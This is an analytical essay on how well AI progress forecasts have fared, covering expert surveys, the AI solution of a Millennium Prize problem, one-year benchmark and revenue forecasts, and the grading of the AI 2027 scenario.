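Surveys at least include people who don't make bold public predictions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

A larger series of surveys uses the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the combined forecasts from the first three surveys. They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

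| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The even-odds date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, so respondents had good reason to change their minds. But their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the even-odds date moved earlier by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, which left less room for a large shift, but the HLMI forecast moved more even as a proportion of the time remaining. It's hard to see what evidence would move the date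 for all tasks together so much more than the dates for individual tasks.

The wording of the question affects forecasts more than the year of the survey. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 24 years, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation within 93 years. The surprising gap between the two forecasts was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

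Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for HLMI. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates.

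Another difference in wording doubled the forecast wait for HLMI. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of HLMI arriving within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years for the same 50% chance. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

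Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts also make choices when they fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves. Suppose 51% of researchers are certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and 49% are certain that it will arrive in 2100. If analysts average the probabilities, as Grace and colleagues do, the combined forecast reaches 50% in 2035. If two researchers in every hundred switch from 2035 to 2100, it reaches 50% in 2100. Averaging the dates instead would give 2067 in the first case and 2068 in the second. Real opinions are less divided, but the example shows how a small change of opinion can move a combined median a long way.

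The researchers who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a strong bias, though researchers in industry, where the most capable models are built, were only 61% as likely to respond as researchers overall.

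### The unsolved mathematics problem

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey in the series, from 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous mathematics problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. People had solved only one of them by 2024.

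Researchers in the 2023 survey had expected such a solution in 27 years, around 2050. If anything, they had become slightly more pessimistic after another year of progress.

On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof, by an internal AI system, that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. A version in the proof-checking language Lean accompanies it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, followed in November.

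Whether these proofs count depends on the exact question. In the 2023 version, the AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and has to solve one "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis probably doesn't count, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

Navier–Stokes comes much closer. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining problems, nearly the same list as in the question. The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000 and cost millions of dollars in computing. The agents had the proof after about 88 hours. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and supplied the computers, but OpenAI credits the agents with the mathematics.

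The proof also caused a dispute about credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that it started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. This matters a great deal for credit but less for scoring the forecast, because every model learns from human mathematics and the 2023 wording excludes only help given after the AI receives the list.

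If the 2024 survey kept that wording, its median forecast was about 28 years too late. The error may be slightly larger, because the researchers were asked to count a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could build an AI for it within a year.

Some respondents may have given 2026 a reasonable chance, even though the median forecast was later. Todd also picked one of the biggest misses from a long list of tasks. Still, the respondents seem to have misjudged which tasks were hard as well as how fast AI would improve. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve a Millennium problem, and that order now looks wrong.

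Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he too gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Even OpenAI's researchers, who had access to the model a week before the announcement, were surprised. One of them, Noam Brown, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

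Simon expected computers to prove important theorems decades too early, and AI researchers in 2024 expected AI to solve famous problems decades too late.

### Forecasts one or two years ahead

Shorter forecasts have done better. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the survey, which had 421 respondents. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

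| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
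| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five tests were good. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 had already reached 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. A few forecasts for RE-Bench were above the highest possible score, which was about 1.8.

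These were not typical forecasters, though. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the larger surveys did.

Todd also scored forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute panel. He joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had been almost exactly right about the same test, although they made their forecasts more than half a year earlier.

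The panel also underestimated progress on METR's task horizon. Most members expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right in October. He expected AI to score 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. He attributes his own errors to two mistakes. First, he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. Second, he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20% on the S-shaped curve that test scores tend to follow.

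The leaders of AI companies erred the other way. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks that as a miss, along with Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was right. But it selects the "loudest" public predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

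### Money and jobs

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and it hasn't had a large one. This was a fairly easy forecast, since someone who knew nothing about AI and expected the economy to carry on as usual would have made it too.

AI companies' revenue was much harder to predict. The AI Digest respondents underestimated it by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure, from August 2024. But the more optimistic respondents assumed revenue would triple, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion. Superforecasters on the institute's panel later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

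Forecasters correctly expected the wider economy to change slowly, but they misjudged how much customers would pay for AI in the meantime. The AI Digest respondents predicted test scores more accurately than revenue, so forecasters aren't generally better at judging AI's economic effects than its test scores.

The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk from "medium" to "high", and it did. They also gave a 40% chance of a similar increase for persuasion, but that forecast cannot be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

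### AI 2027 and its authors

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Many readers thought its timeline was much too fast. The scenario includes enough numerical predictions to check, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

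They found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development two years ahead in the scenario would take about three years (24/0.65 ≈ 37 months). In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

Accuracy varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario's revenue figure for the largest AI company was $38 billion, far below Anthropic's actual rate of about $65 billion.

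The overall score also depends on how the graders combine the items. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75% or more. Progress on METR's task horizon was at 104% of the pace in a central projection from the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace in the team's published graph, because the graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower averages, even though forecasters who grade their own work have an incentive to be generous.

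The scenario described what its authors thought the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their medians. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 when they published it. His later forecasts concern several milestones, so the dates in this table are comparable only where the milestone is the same:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
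| Early 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates back by about two years in 2025, then forward again by about two years during 2026, so that he expected the milestones sooner. His colleagues were more cautious. In August, Brendan Halstead's median for the Automated Coder was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. By November, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave estimates between 35% and 65% for the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

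It can be reasonable to change a forecast. If Kokotajlo had moved his dates later every year, readers could have predicted the next delay and corrected for it. People who respond to evidence can be expected to move their dates both earlier and later. But such changes also show how little the evidence at any one time had settled about the dates.

The group made its last revision after its model failed conspicuously. From METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error but reached no strong conclusion.

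The estimate of the speed-up is rough and could also be wrong, so its large mismatch with the model is a reason to doubt both. One of the group's methods keeps only the simulated futures in which the speed-up is 1.7-fold, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. The date moves later if the futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. Extending the trend in how much faster engineers think AI makes them gives mid-2028.

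Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share, below half, would weaken the revision considerably. Even if the share were exactly half, AI's contribution to a doubling in pace would be only 1.4-fold (the square root of two). METR's calculation across all developers also weakens the revision, because it gave an overall speed-up of only 1.4-fold. If AI's share of that were 80%, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold.

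Other doubters mainly dispute what follows from the measurements. Epoch AI notes that Ege Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades, and contrasts him with Lifland. People can agree about how fast test scores will rise and still disagree about how close a perfect score would be to HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel's median for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2050, which is also still much later than the AI Futures Project's forecast. At least one of these forecasts is probably badly wrong, but the panel's median could remain plausible through many more years of rapid progress on tests.

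### From short misses to long forecasts

Most recent forecasts that missed predicted progress that was too slow, but this is partly because of when people check. If a forecast says something will happen in 2054 and it happens by 2026, the forecast is already wrong, but nobody can show before 2054 that it was too early. Todd's scores have the same problem on a smaller scale. In October 2026 he could see that AI had already beaten a forecast for the end of the year, but not that it would fall short of one. The reverse was true in 2012, when only the optimists' dates had passed.

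The AI Digest forecasts avoid this problem because they were all for 2025 and could be checked at the same time. They erred in both directions and did not strongly tend to underestimate progress on tests. But these forecasters expected unusually fast progress. Most forecasters have probably underestimated recent progress, while those with the shortest timelines have probably been about right or expected progress to be somewhat faster than it was.

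The misses also count for less than they would if they were independent. Faster progress since 2024 raised mathematics scores, programming scores and task horizons, and presumably revenue as well. Someone who failed to foresee that one change would have missed on all of these measures, so the misses amount to roughly one error.

A more serious weakness is that short-range accuracy doesn't clearly distinguish between people with different long-range views. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. A thirty-year forecast depends on how capable AI can become, when the current trend will end and which task AI will learn to do last, but a forecaster can extend a trend by one year without an opinion on any of these.

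Yet a forecast for 2054 also implies something about 2026, and that part can be tested. Suppose that in 2024 one researcher gave a 10% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and another gave 1%. Both thought it unlikely, but once AI has solved one by then, someone who had trusted them equally should favour the first by ten to one on when AI will master the rest of mathematics. The shift should be smaller for the date of HLMI, because HLMI requires AI to do even the hardest task, and solving famous mathematics problems evidently wasn't the hardest.
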